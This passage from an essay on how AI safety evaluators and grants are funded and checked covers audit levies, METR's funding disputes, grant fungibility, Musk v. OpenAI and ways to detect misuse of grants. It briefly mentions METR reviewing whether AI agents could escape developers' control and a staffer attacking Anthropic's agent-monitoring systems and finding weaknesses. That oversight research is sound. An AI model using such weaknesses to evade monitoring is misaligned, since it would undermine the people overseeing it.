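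A regulator can compel access to a model, but a government body without that power can depend on the developer's consent, just as a charity does. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading, publicly funded British safety institute.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they call for research rather than recommend a single model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work. Their caution makes sense. Some of them also have an interest in the answer, since the many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and a company that insures AI, although being listed doesn't mean that a person endorses every claim.

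### A levy in numbers

Suppose that six developers have combined annual revenue of $200 billion, and that a thorough audit of one of them takes 20 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, plus $2 million for computing and secure offices. That comes to $10 million per developer. A levy might then have to cover the following:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Six audits | $60M |
| Repeat checks on a fifth of the audit work | $12M |
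| Writing standards and training auditors | $25M |
| Running the scheme | $3M |
| Total | $100M |

If each developer pays in proportion to its revenue, its fee is

fee = B × (R ÷ T)

where B is the budget, R is the developer's revenue and T is the combined revenue of all six. The rate here is $100 million out of $200 billion, or 0.05%. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would pay $30 million, and one with $5 billion would pay $2.5 million. An equal split would charge each of them $16.7 million, which is a third of 1% of the small developer's revenue.

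These figures are invented, and the salaries in particular could be too low. But even if the audits cost five times as much, the levy would still be well below 1% of revenue. For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing.

The scheme should set the audit budget first, then choose the levy rate that will raise it. With a fixed rate of 0.05%, the money for audits would halve if developers' revenue halved in a downturn. With a fixed budget, the rate would rise to 0.1% and the scheme could keep its auditors. The levy would also have to be compulsory, because otherwise any of the six developers could leave and still use the standards the other five pay for.

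Revenue is a poor measure of risk because a small developer with a dangerous unreleased model might earn, and therefore pay, almost nothing. That doesn't matter much as long as the amount a developer pays doesn't affect how closely auditors examine it. Who controls the pool matters more. If executives of the six developers sat on its board, they could cut the budget after an embarrassing report, and the scheme would have much the same problem as the auditee-pays model.

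### Who pays at the moment

METR comes closest to a standing evaluator that developers don't pay. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it reviews the companies' own risk reports. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

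METR has raised tens of millions of dollars while refusing the companies' money. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, part of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over six months.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. If the companies withdrew this access, donors could pay the list price for METR to use public models, but not unreleased ones, which aren't for sale. Developers therefore have some leverage even over an evaluator they don't pay. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors depend on good relations for future access and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardize it.

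One recent agreement reduces that pressure. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. It can also tell the public what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By contrast, SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, needs the company's permission to publish.

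Developers also pay into common funds. Several of them back the Alignment Project, but the British AI Security Institute leads the selection of projects, so a researcher who embarrasses one of the companies isn't asking that company for the next grant. The Project pays for research, not audits, but an audit pool could use the same structure. A complication for such a pool is that the Institute also tests some of the contributors' models and relies on those companies for access.

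The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the fund at first, but when Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over. The companies' association now runs a fund that pays for outside research on their products. Outside experts can still review the applications, but the change shows why a pooled fund's rules should specify what happens if its independent administrator closes.

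Recent measures are increasing demand for audits faster than they are changing who pays. Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to obtain an independent audit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations and doesn't mention who pays for them. When a rule requires a company to have an auditor but doesn't set up a pool, the company normally hires and pays the auditor itself. Both measures will therefore probably lead to the auditee-pays model unless regulators or the signatories add to them.

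### The dispute over METR and Anthropic shares

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. Two days later, in a post on X that drew nearly five million views, the Substack writer Bass (2026) claimed that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. He said Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7 billion, into Good Ventures, which funds much of the AI safety field. If Anthropic failed, he argued, METR's funders would suffer, so METR couldn't risk being critical. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote, and he called for Congress to investigate.

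Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. Neither reply fully answers the charge, because Bass mainly described an institutional interest, and Good Ventures is Coefficient's founding partner.

Some of what Bass describes has support in public records or reporting. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't list Anthropic by name, so it can't confirm Bass's claim that the shares make up most of the portfolio. Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky is also married to Daniela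 Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and is Dario's sister.

The link between this money and METR is harder to document. METR's list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. It also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz contributed to that fund's 2026 round. Some of his money may have reached METR that way or by another route. METR is not on Anthropic's payroll in the ordinary sense, and Protos did not verify Bass's claims.

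A rough calculation suggests that the financial incentive is weak even if the route exists. Suppose a harsh METR report would cut Anthropic's value by 1%. A $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets a year, its annual grants would fall by about $3.9 million, and if 2% of those grants reached METR, METR would lose about $77,000 a year. METR has just raised $71 million, largely because people trust it, and would lose far more if it were caught hiding something.

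Social ties and access to Anthropic seem a more serious concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that the rules for accountants would treat such relationships as conflicts of interest, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* makes the milder point that METR takes no money directly from Anthropic but belongs to the same professional circles.

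METR's published work gives some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and METR published the fact that this work had found new weaknesses. But thezvi's later commentary, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low, and a sceptic could see that as criticism Anthropic can tolerate.

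A few critical reports can't establish whether other reports were too lenient. In Gujarat, the researchers checked auditors' reports by sending someone else to measure the same chimneys. Similarly, a second evaluator with different funders and social ties could get the same access to Anthropic and repeat part of METR's work. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the companies could arrange these checks for each other's evaluators at modest cost.

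### When safety money depends on AI shares

Bass's argument is weak as an account of METR's motives, but it raises a real problem for the field, because so much of the field's money comes from people who own AI shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (September 2026) linked the next wave of philanthropy to two stock-market listings, and Anthropic's has since taken place.

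Anthropic's value rose by more than half between the May valuation and 20 November, and it could fall as fast. If a foundation has $10 billion in assets, including $7 billion in AI shares, and gives away 5% of its assets a year, its annual grants total $500 million. If the shares lost 80% of their value, the foundation would have $4.4 billion left and its annual grants would drop to $220 million.

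A serious accident might cause the fall in share prices, and independent investigators' funders would then be cutting budgets just when the public needed those investigators most. Developers under financial pressure might also cut their own safety teams. A slump could slow the development of new models and so leave less to evaluate, but this would only partly offset the problem because existing models would still be in use.

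Dependence on AI shares may also influence what foundations fund. A foundation with most of its wealth in one developer would lose money if it funded a successful campaign for strict regulation of that developer. Its staff may be willing to accept the loss, as several funders' records suggest, but outsiders can't easily tell. Coefficient's policy of donating its new AI equity removes only part of this conflict.

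A foundation can reduce both problems by steadily selling AI shares and holding other assets. It can also commit several years of funding in cash, so that a grantee's wages don't depend on next year's share price. Evaluators can look for donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose money originally came from oil, and the AI Security Institute, which British taxpayers fund. Ministers can change their minds after an election, but that risk has little to do with Anthropic's share price. An evaluator funded by both AI wealth and other sources is less likely to lose all its funding at once.

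### Project money and standing teams

How evaluators are paid matters as well as who pays them. A project grant suits a single evaluation with a known set of tests and an end date, but it works poorly for a standing team, which has to stay in place between projects.

Suppose an evaluator employs 20 people at a total cost of $8 million a year, and funders pay $1.5 million for each evaluation. With six evaluations a year, it makes a surplus of $1 million. With four, it loses $2 million because it still needs the same staff. The number of evaluations depends mostly on when developers release models, which the evaluator can't control. If it lays people off during a quiet period, it may not get them back, since they would most likely go to work for the developers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for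 staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who understand the latest research.

Incidents are even less predictable than releases. In June 2026, nobody could have written a project proposal for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, give a more general reason to pay for continuity. They define an independent evaluator as one that can form and publish its own judgment, run and repeat the tests, and keep going over time. An organisation can have one of these abilities without the others, for instance if it publishes freely but relies on computing it may lose next month. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, those that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, model access and funding they needed were at most partly independent.

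The paper counts philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, provided the funder can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. It counts computing credits only in part, because the provider can usually stop them. By this standard, a three-year grant is better than three one-year grants for the same total, because a funder with a say over renewal every year has some of the leverage a client has, even if it never uses it.

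Epoch AI receives both project grants and general support. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists several awards from Coefficient for particular purposes, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 for work on FrontierMath. It also lists $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, which Epoch may spend on any part of its mission. General support can pay for staff who move between projects, and it reduces Epoch's need to take a developer's money for its next benchmark.

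Similarly, the audit levy pool in the example above might pay each approved auditor both an annual retainer that covers its core staff and a fixed fee for each audit it is assigned. To keep the retainer from becoming a reward for pleasing the pool's managers, the contract could run for five years and end early only if repeat checks found false reporting or a serious security breach.

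## What does it mean to use a grant as intended?

People who complain that a charity misused a grant may mean that the director stole the money, or that the charity spent it honestly on research that another donor was about to fund. Not all such failures break the grant agreement, even when the funder loses the full value of the grant.

### Five ways a grant can fail

In the earlier example, three researchers received $150,000 to spend a year building a test for deception. Suppose their director pays $20,000 of it to a consulting firm that she secretly owns and that does no work. This is theft, which is always a breach of the agreement and a crime. The charity's books may show an ordinary invoice, so the evidence usually has to come from other sources, such as the company register or colleagues who never met the consultant.

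The researchers might instead charge the grant for a real expense that the funder's rules forbid. An expense the rules permit is called an allowable cost. If the funder caps overheads at 10% of the grant, as the Foresight Institute does in its call, the charity can charge up to $15,000 for rent and administration. If it charges $22,000, it breaches the agreement by $7,000, even though it needed the office and paid a fair rent. Anyone who compares the ledger with the rules can find the breach, and the charity can usually fix it by paying the $7,000 from other income.

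Spending on a different purpose is harder to detect. Two of the researchers might spend half the year on a paper on AI regulation. Their salaries are an allowable cost and the payroll is accurate, so the funder would have to use timesheets, code, drafts and interviews to find out what they worked on. This is a breach if the agreement limits the money to the test and the funder never approved a change. It may not be a breach if the money was for anything in the charity's mission.

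The researchers could also do the promised work badly. For example, they might never try their test on a model they know to be deceptive, and it might turn out to give honest and deceptive models the same score. Noticing this takes a specialist. An honest attempt at an idea that doesn't work doesn't count as doing the work badly. A research grant normally commits the recipient to attempt the work, not to succeed, so even poor research seldom breaches the agreement unless the researchers promised a specific product or lied about their results.

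Finally, the researchers might build an excellent test that they would have built anyway, because another foundation had already offered them $150,000. A grant's additionality is the work that would not have happened without it. Here it is zero, unless the other foundation then spends its money on something else worthwhile. The project's accounts would look perfect, so the funder would need to know about the other offer to discover the problem. The researchers would be in breach only if they had concealed that offer when the funder asked.

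If there was an 80% chance that someone else would have paid for the test, a $150,000 grant spent honestly buys an expected $30,000 of additional work. The funder's expected loss of $120,000 is six times what the director stole in the first example. Theft still deserves more attention than the amount alone would justify, because a director who gets away with it will probably do it again.

### How an agreement records the purpose

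The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on a stated project or type of cost. The agreement normally includes a budget. For the deception test, this might be $110,000 for wages, $20,000 for computing, $5,000 for travel and $15,000 for overheads.

Research rarely follows its budget exactly, so agreements allow some changes without permission. Under the general US rules for federal grants, an agency may require approval on larger awards once transfers between types of direct cost exceed 10% of the budget. With the same threshold, the researchers could move $12,000 from wages to computing without asking. The rules also require approval for a change in the project's scope or the departure of a key person, regardless of how much money moves.

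The wording of a grant's purpose matters more than its budget. If the agreement is for "2,000 test questions for a named model" and the developer withdraws that model partway through the grant, the researchers must get permission to change the plan or finish something useless. If it is for "a public test for deception in leading models", they can switch to another model, and the funder can still object if they write a paper on regulation instead.

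An agreement can also give the funder the right to stop payments, reclaim unspent money and demand repayment of misspent money. The right to repayment is often worth little, because a charity that has spent $75,000 on the wrong project, mostly on wages, can't repay it if it has no other assets. A funder who pays in instalments can at least withhold the other $75,000.

### Why funders choose general support

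Most of these terms don't apply to a general support grant, which the recipient may spend on any part of its mission. Nearly all the awards that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for 2025 and 2026 are for general support, though many name a project. For example, the Fund recommended $927,000 in 2026 for SecureBio's own general support. SecureBio is also the receiving charity for $692,000 of general support for the SecureDNA Foundation, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio can choose how to use the first sum but has to spend the second on SecureDNA.

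Grants to companies specify a field of work. TamperSec's $598,000, for example, is for hardware security that helps to verify AI systems and protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The description has to identify the work that donors mean to support because a company can do anything legal that its owners want, unlike a charity, whose whole mission should already be charitable.

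With general support, a funder can verify little more than that the charity received the money, still pursues its mission, obeys the law and hasn't enriched its insiders. A Lightcone donor who had imagined paying for new software might be disappointed that some of the money in effect went on mortgage interest, but running the campus is part of Lightcone's work, so Lightcone didn't misuse the money.

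Funders accept this partly because researchers often learn halfway through a project that they should be doing something else. General support also pays for accountants, security and savings, which few donors would choose to fund as a project, and it takes little staff time to administer. Manifund reports that the organisation running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds lists ten staff and that the 2026 main round recommended 115 grants, so the staff would struggle to approve every budget change.

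The disadvantage is that the funder depends on the people in charge. If they leave or their priorities change, the money can go to other work, and the funder's main remedy is to refuse the next grant. This risk is smaller at an organization that only runs evaluations than at a university. The funder could restrict the university's grant to evaluations, but that may achieve less than it seems to.

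### When every receipt is correct

Suppose a research body has $3 million a year of its own. It spends $1 million on evaluations and $2 million on conferences and policy work. A funder then gives it $1 million that it may spend only on evaluations.

| | No grant | Body leaves its own money in place | Body moves its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money spent on evaluations | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Grant spent on evaluations | $0 | $1M | $1M |
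| **Total spent on evaluations** | **$1M** | **$2M** | **$1M** |
| Spent on conferences and policy | $2M | $2M | $3M |

In the last column, the body spends the whole grant on real evaluations and has receipts for all of it. But its evaluation spending hasn't risen, and the grant has in effect paid for $1 million of conferences and policy work. This is possible because money is fungible, meaning a grant for one purpose can free the recipient's own money for another.

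An auditor who looks only at the grant's receipts can't detect this. The funder needs the body's total spending on evaluations from all sources, and a forecast of what that total would have been without the grant. The share of the grant that added to evaluation spending is

additional share = (S − F) ÷ G

where S is actual spending, F is the forecast and G is the grant. In the last column this is (1 − 1) ÷ 1, or zero.

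The forecast is the difficult part. If another funder was about to withdraw and evaluation spending would have fallen to $400,000, the same $1 million total means that 60% of the grant was additional. If the body had already planned to expand to $1.5 million, only half of the grant was additional, even though spending rose from $1 million to $2 million. The applicant usually supplies the forecast and has a reason to make it low. A budget the board approved before anyone mentioned the grant is more credible, as are the accounts of similar organisations that narrowly missed an award. The funder must also check that "evaluations" means the same thing in both years, because the body could raise the total just by relabelling part of the director's salary.

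Moving the money doesn't normally breach a restricted grant, but the funder can forbid it by requiring the body to keep spending $1 million of its own on evaluations. American law applies a similar rule, known as "supplement, not supplant", to federal money for schools with many poor pupils. Such a rule needs an exception for a body that loses income, which might otherwise have to cut something more valuable to protect its evaluations.

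A grantee can move only as much of its own money to other uses as it would have spent on the work without the grant. If it would have spent $1 million on evaluations anyway, a $5 million grant for evaluations would have to raise that spending by at least $4 million. If it had planned no evaluations, the whole grant would add to evaluation spending. A restriction has the most effect when the work is new or the grant is much larger than the existing programme. In other cases, the funder should ask what the grantee would do with an extra $1 million of general support, because that is roughly what the funder is paying for.

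### How often aid money moves

Economists have studied fungibility mostly in foreign aid, where governments publish their spending by sector. In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), Tarhan Feyzioglu, Vinaya Swaroop and Min Zhu tracked concessional loans that donors had earmarked for particular sectors. When governments received loans for agriculture, education or energy, they cut their own spending on those sectors and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communications fully reached the sector donors intended.

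Later estimates vary widely. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Chunling Lu and colleagues, 2010) found that each dollar of health aid to a government was associated with a fall of between 43 cents and $1.14 in the government's own health spending. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on a few outlying and unreliable observations.

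In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (2013), Nicolas Van de Sijpe identified a problem with many older studies. Donors often pay for training and experts directly, so the money never enters the government's accounts. A researcher who counts this aid but sees no rise in recorded government spending will conclude that the government diverted it. When Van de Sijpe separated this aid from aid that does enter the government's accounts, he found much less diversion in education and health. A funder could make the same mistake with an AI evaluator that receives computing credits and leaves them out of its accounts.

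Recipients can also shift money to a closely related use. Dominique van de Walle and Ren Mu (2007) studied a World Bank project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. The project areas repaired fewer kilometres than the money should have paid for, but they built more new roads, so the aid was still mostly spent on roads, though not entirely on the repairs the donor asked for.

These studies show that some displacement is common, but they don't support a standard discount for it. The figures also transfer poorly to AI safety. A finance ministry, a large university or a large company can move money among dozens of programmes. An organisation that only evaluates AI models can do little with freed money except save it or do more evaluations, although its other donors may give less.

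### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the field's main legal test of what a donor can do when a charity changes direction. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter at first and $12.7 million for its office rent. He claimed he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

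OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports. The evidence on this was mixed. The judge cited Musk's own testimony for the two conditions. Emails from September 2017 show Musk refusing to give more without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Sam Altman replying that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. But Musk had already given most of the money by then, and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

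The legal question was whether the gifts had created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use property for a particular charitable purpose. The judge relied on a standard summary of American trust law. A gift for an institution's "general purposes" creates no trust under that summary, but a gift for something specific, such as medical research, does, even if the institution was already doing it. She found enough evidence on both sides to need a trial. A donor who writes "general support" on a grant may therefore be giving up this kind of claim, along with the right to approve budgets.

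The trial didn't settle the question. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered his underlying allegations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had filed in August 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off as August 2021 for his first claim and August 2022 for his second. Musk had argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent only in 2023. However, Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019.

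The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported its finding and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, 2026). She also dismissed the related claim against Microsoft. Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026).

Musk immediately said he would appeal. But a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end, and other parts are unfinished, including his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal sooner. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis that follows the case to 10 August, reports that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The appeal that International Business Times describes is in a different case, about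 trade secrets. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator, who may help the parties settle everything together.

The case gives donors a reason to write down their conditions and to act quickly. A charity that drifts from its purpose over several years may never take a single step that seems worth a lawsuit, but the time limit for suing starts when the donor should have noticed. A donor could require the charity to confirm each year that it still meets the conditions, which would make it easier to establish when a breach occurred.

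### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

A funder with a signed agreement can sue for breach of contract. Without one, the donor's position is weaker and depends on the state. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers took a view more favorable to donors in January 2026, when she allowed Musk to sue if he could prove a specific purpose for his donations.

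Her ruling reviews how California reached this position. Until 1964 only the state's attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed trustees and others with a special interest to sue too, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity. In 2005 an appeal court allowed a foundation to sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a gift for a professorship. Under the foundation's terms, the money would go to another medical school if the university didn't meet the gift's conditions. AI safety funders could copy that clause. It is more useful than a right to a refund when the donor can't take the money back, and it gives a second organisation a reason to check that the first meets the conditions.

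Musk had given through an intermediary charity and through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money and only take the donor's advice. The judge held that this didn't prevent him from suing. The ruling matters in AI safety, where a fiscal sponsor often receives the grant. Six of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards for 2026 go to one such charity, Ashgro. But a single trial judge made this ruling, and other courts needn't follow it.

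Donors also have mixed motives. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), a commentary from the University of Western Australia, presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

An attorney general acts for the public and can intervene before a charity changes its structure. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring instead of suing to stop it. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not the interests of shareholders, on questions of safety and security. In England and Wales, a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, can investigate a charity, freeze its bank accounts and remove its trustees. In the United States, federal tax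 authorities can revoke a charity's tax exemption, which punishes the charity but doesn't return its money to the original purpose.

Public officials have limited time and tend to focus on large sums and clear abuses. They are unlikely to pursue three researchers who spent half of a $150,000 grant on the wrong paper, and a lawsuit could cost the funder more than it would recover. For a grant of that size, the funder's realistic options are to stop the remaining payments, refuse to renew, and tell other funders why.

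## How is grant spending checked?

A funder can check a grant at any time from the application until years after the last payment. Early checks concern who will receive the money, and later ones compare spending records with each other and with the work. Suppose the charity with $150,000 for a deception test also has a US government grant for a project on monitoring AI agents, and has to divide some costs between the two.

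### Before the award

The funder first has to confirm that the charity exists and that the applicants run it. It can look up the charity's registration, compare the directors' names with identity documents, and match the bank account to the charity's name. A fraudster might send a forged registration letter, or an email in the director's name with new bank details. The funder can detect the forged letter by checking the public register, and the fake email by calling a number it already had, not the one in the email.

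The funder also needs to know who could stop the director from misusing the money. If she approves her own expenses and the only other board members are her husband and her brother, nobody inside the charity is likely to question a false invoice. The funder can require a second signature on large payments and ask for a list of the directors' business interests. A director could leave out a consulting firm she secretly owned, but the omission would be evidence against her if the company register showed her as an owner.

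Federal agencies in the US also search a government database for people and organisations that the government has barred from receiving awards.

### Paying in stages

If the funder pays all $150,000 at the start, later checks can find a loss but can't prevent it. With four quarterly payments of $37,500, the funder can read the first quarter's report before making the second payment.

Under reimbursement, the charity pays its bills first and then claims the money back. It could claim for an invoice it never paid, so the funder should ask for the bank statement as well as the invoice. A more careful fraudster would pay the invoice, claim the money, and then get a refund from a cooperative supplier. The invoice and the first bank statement would both be genuine, so only someone who read the next month's statement would notice the refund.

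### A salary split between two grants

Most accounting software lets a charity attach a code to each transaction. If the deception test has one code and the monitoring project has another, the charity can record which grant pays for each cost as it arises. Without codes, someone has to assign the costs to grants at the end of the year, and can pick whichever receipts fit each budget.

Suppose one researcher costs the charity $5,000 a month, including taxes and pension, and spends 60% of her time on the deception test and 40% on monitoring. An auditor could follow her pay from the bank to the research:

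| Record | What a false one might look like | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment of $3,600 to the researcher | Wages for an invented employee | Tax filings, or a conversation with the supposed employee |
| Payroll report with a total cost of $5,000 | A pension contribution the charity never made | A statement from the pension provider |
| Ledger entries of $3,000 and $2,000 | $3,000 charged to each grant | Adding up her salary charges across all grants |
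| Time record of 60% and 40% | Percentages copied from the budget at the end of the year | File dates, calendars and travel records |
| Code, notes and drafts | Old work presented as new | Version history, or questions from a specialist |

A single funder would struggle to detect the false ledger entries. The charity would collect $6,000 for a $5,000 salary by charging two funders 60% each, but each funder would see only a plausible share of the researcher's time. Under the Uniform Guidance, the US government's general rules for its grants, salary records must cover everything the employer pays the person to do, and the shares can't add up to more than 100% (eCFR, *Cost Principles*).

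An auditor with access to all the charity's accounts can check that total. The check is harder if different organisations hold the grants. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half through one charity and half through another. This arrangement is legitimate, but neither charity's books alone would necessarily show all of a researcher's time.

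The time record is the least reliable part of this check because the researcher usually fills it in herself. A supervisor who confirms it each month can correct mistakes while people still remember what they did. If the record shows exactly 60% and 40% every month, even when she spent two weeks at a conference on monitoring, somebody probably copied the percentages from the budget. The Uniform Guidance lets employers charge salaries provisionally from budget estimates, but they must later correct the charges to match the actual work.

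### A cloud-computing invoice

Suppose the charity rents 1,000 hours of computing in a month at a list price of $5 an hour and pays $4,000 after a 20% discount. The provider's usage report shows that 400 hours went to the deception test and 600 to monitoring, so the charity should charge $1,600 to the first grant and $2,400 to the second.

If the charity applied the 40% share to the list price, it would charge the deception grant $2,000, which is $400 too much. Under the federal rules, discounts, rebates and refunds must reduce the charge to the grant. An auditor can find the mistake by comparing the ledger with the bank payment. A credit that the provider applies to a later bill is easier to miss or hide, but a full statement of the charity's account with the provider would show it.

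The provider produces the usage report, so it is harder to falsify than a time record. But the charity's engineers label each computing job with a project name. One of them could run a private consulting job and label it "deception test", and the invoice, bank payment and total hours would still match. To catch this, a checker would have to compare the provider's logs with the experiments in the research report. If the research report describes 50 short tests and the logs show a three-week training run, the researchers should have to explain the difference.

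A cost can also break the rules even when the invoice is genuine. A charity can charge a cost to a federal grant only to the extent that it benefits that grant's project, so if the deception grant runs out in October, the charity can't charge the deception project's remaining hours to the monitoring grant. The cost must also be necessary and reasonable, and the rules define a reasonable cost as no more than a prudent person would have paid in the circumstances. Renting a machine at $10 an hour when one at $5 would do the same job might fail that test.

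### Reports, samples and visits

The charity's financial report adds up these charges and compares them with the budget. A report that exactly matches the budget on every line deserves a closer look, because real spending rarely matches so exactly. The funder can ask for the ledger and check that its totals match the report's. On federal grants, an official who can legally bind the recipient must sign a statement that the report is true and that false information may lead to criminal penalties. The signature makes one person responsible and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance, though it doesn't detect errors or fraud.

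Checking every transaction takes too long, so auditors usually test a sample. If a share f of the transactions is false and the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false transaction is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the charity records 200 transactions and ten are false, a random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one false transaction. If only one is false, the chance is 10%, however large that transaction is. Auditors therefore often test all the largest payments and sample the rest. The chance of detection is lower than these figures because the auditor may not recognise a false record.

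On a site visit, the funder can see whether equipment on the asset list exists and ask each staff member separately what they work on. A director might list a $30,000 server she never bought, or borrow one for the day, so the visitor should compare its serial number with the invoice. An AI safety team may have no equipment and work from four countries. The nearest equivalent is then a video call in which researchers open the cloud account and show the jobs they have run.

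### The independent audit

An ordinary audit gives an opinion on a charity's accounts as a whole. Accounts that correctly record $50,000 of salaries can pass even if a funder's agreement barred the charity from spending the money on those salaries. The US government therefore requires larger recipients of federal grants to have a "single audit", which also tests whether they followed the terms of those grants.

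An organisation needs a single audit if it spends at least $1 million of federal money in a financial year. The threshold was $750,000 for years that began before October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. Smaller recipients must still keep records that officials can inspect, as the State of Tennessee's *Audit Requirement* explains. They generally can't charge a federal grant for an audit they didn't need. But an organisation that passes federal money on to a small charity can pay an accountant to check something narrower, such as whether the charity's costs were allowable.

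Thompson Grants' *Audit Threshold Increases to $1M In Final Revisions to Subpart F* quotes the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the rules, as saying that an audit is no substitute for proper monitoring. One reason is that a recipient normally has up to nine months after its financial year ends to submit the audit, so a false salary charge from January 2026 might not come to light until September 2027. The recipient also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

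The single-audit rules don't cover for-profit recipients, according to OpenGrants' *Managing the Award*. An organisation that passes federal money to a company must therefore include its own spending checks in the agreement. This matters in AI safety because several research groups are companies.

### Getting money back

If a check finds a cost the rules don't allow, the funder can deduct it from the next payment or ask for a refund. A deduction is a simple way to recover the $400 cloud overcharge. Recipients of federal grants must refund disallowed costs with interest, and the government can still recover them after the grant has closed. An agency can also suspend a grant, end it, or bar the recipient from future awards.

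A dishonest recipient may respond with new false records, such as a backdated time record or an invoice for a replacement cost. File histories and suppliers' records can expose these. Deducting the money from a later payment is usually much easier than suing for it, but the funder can't do this after making the final payment.

### The dispute over American grant rules

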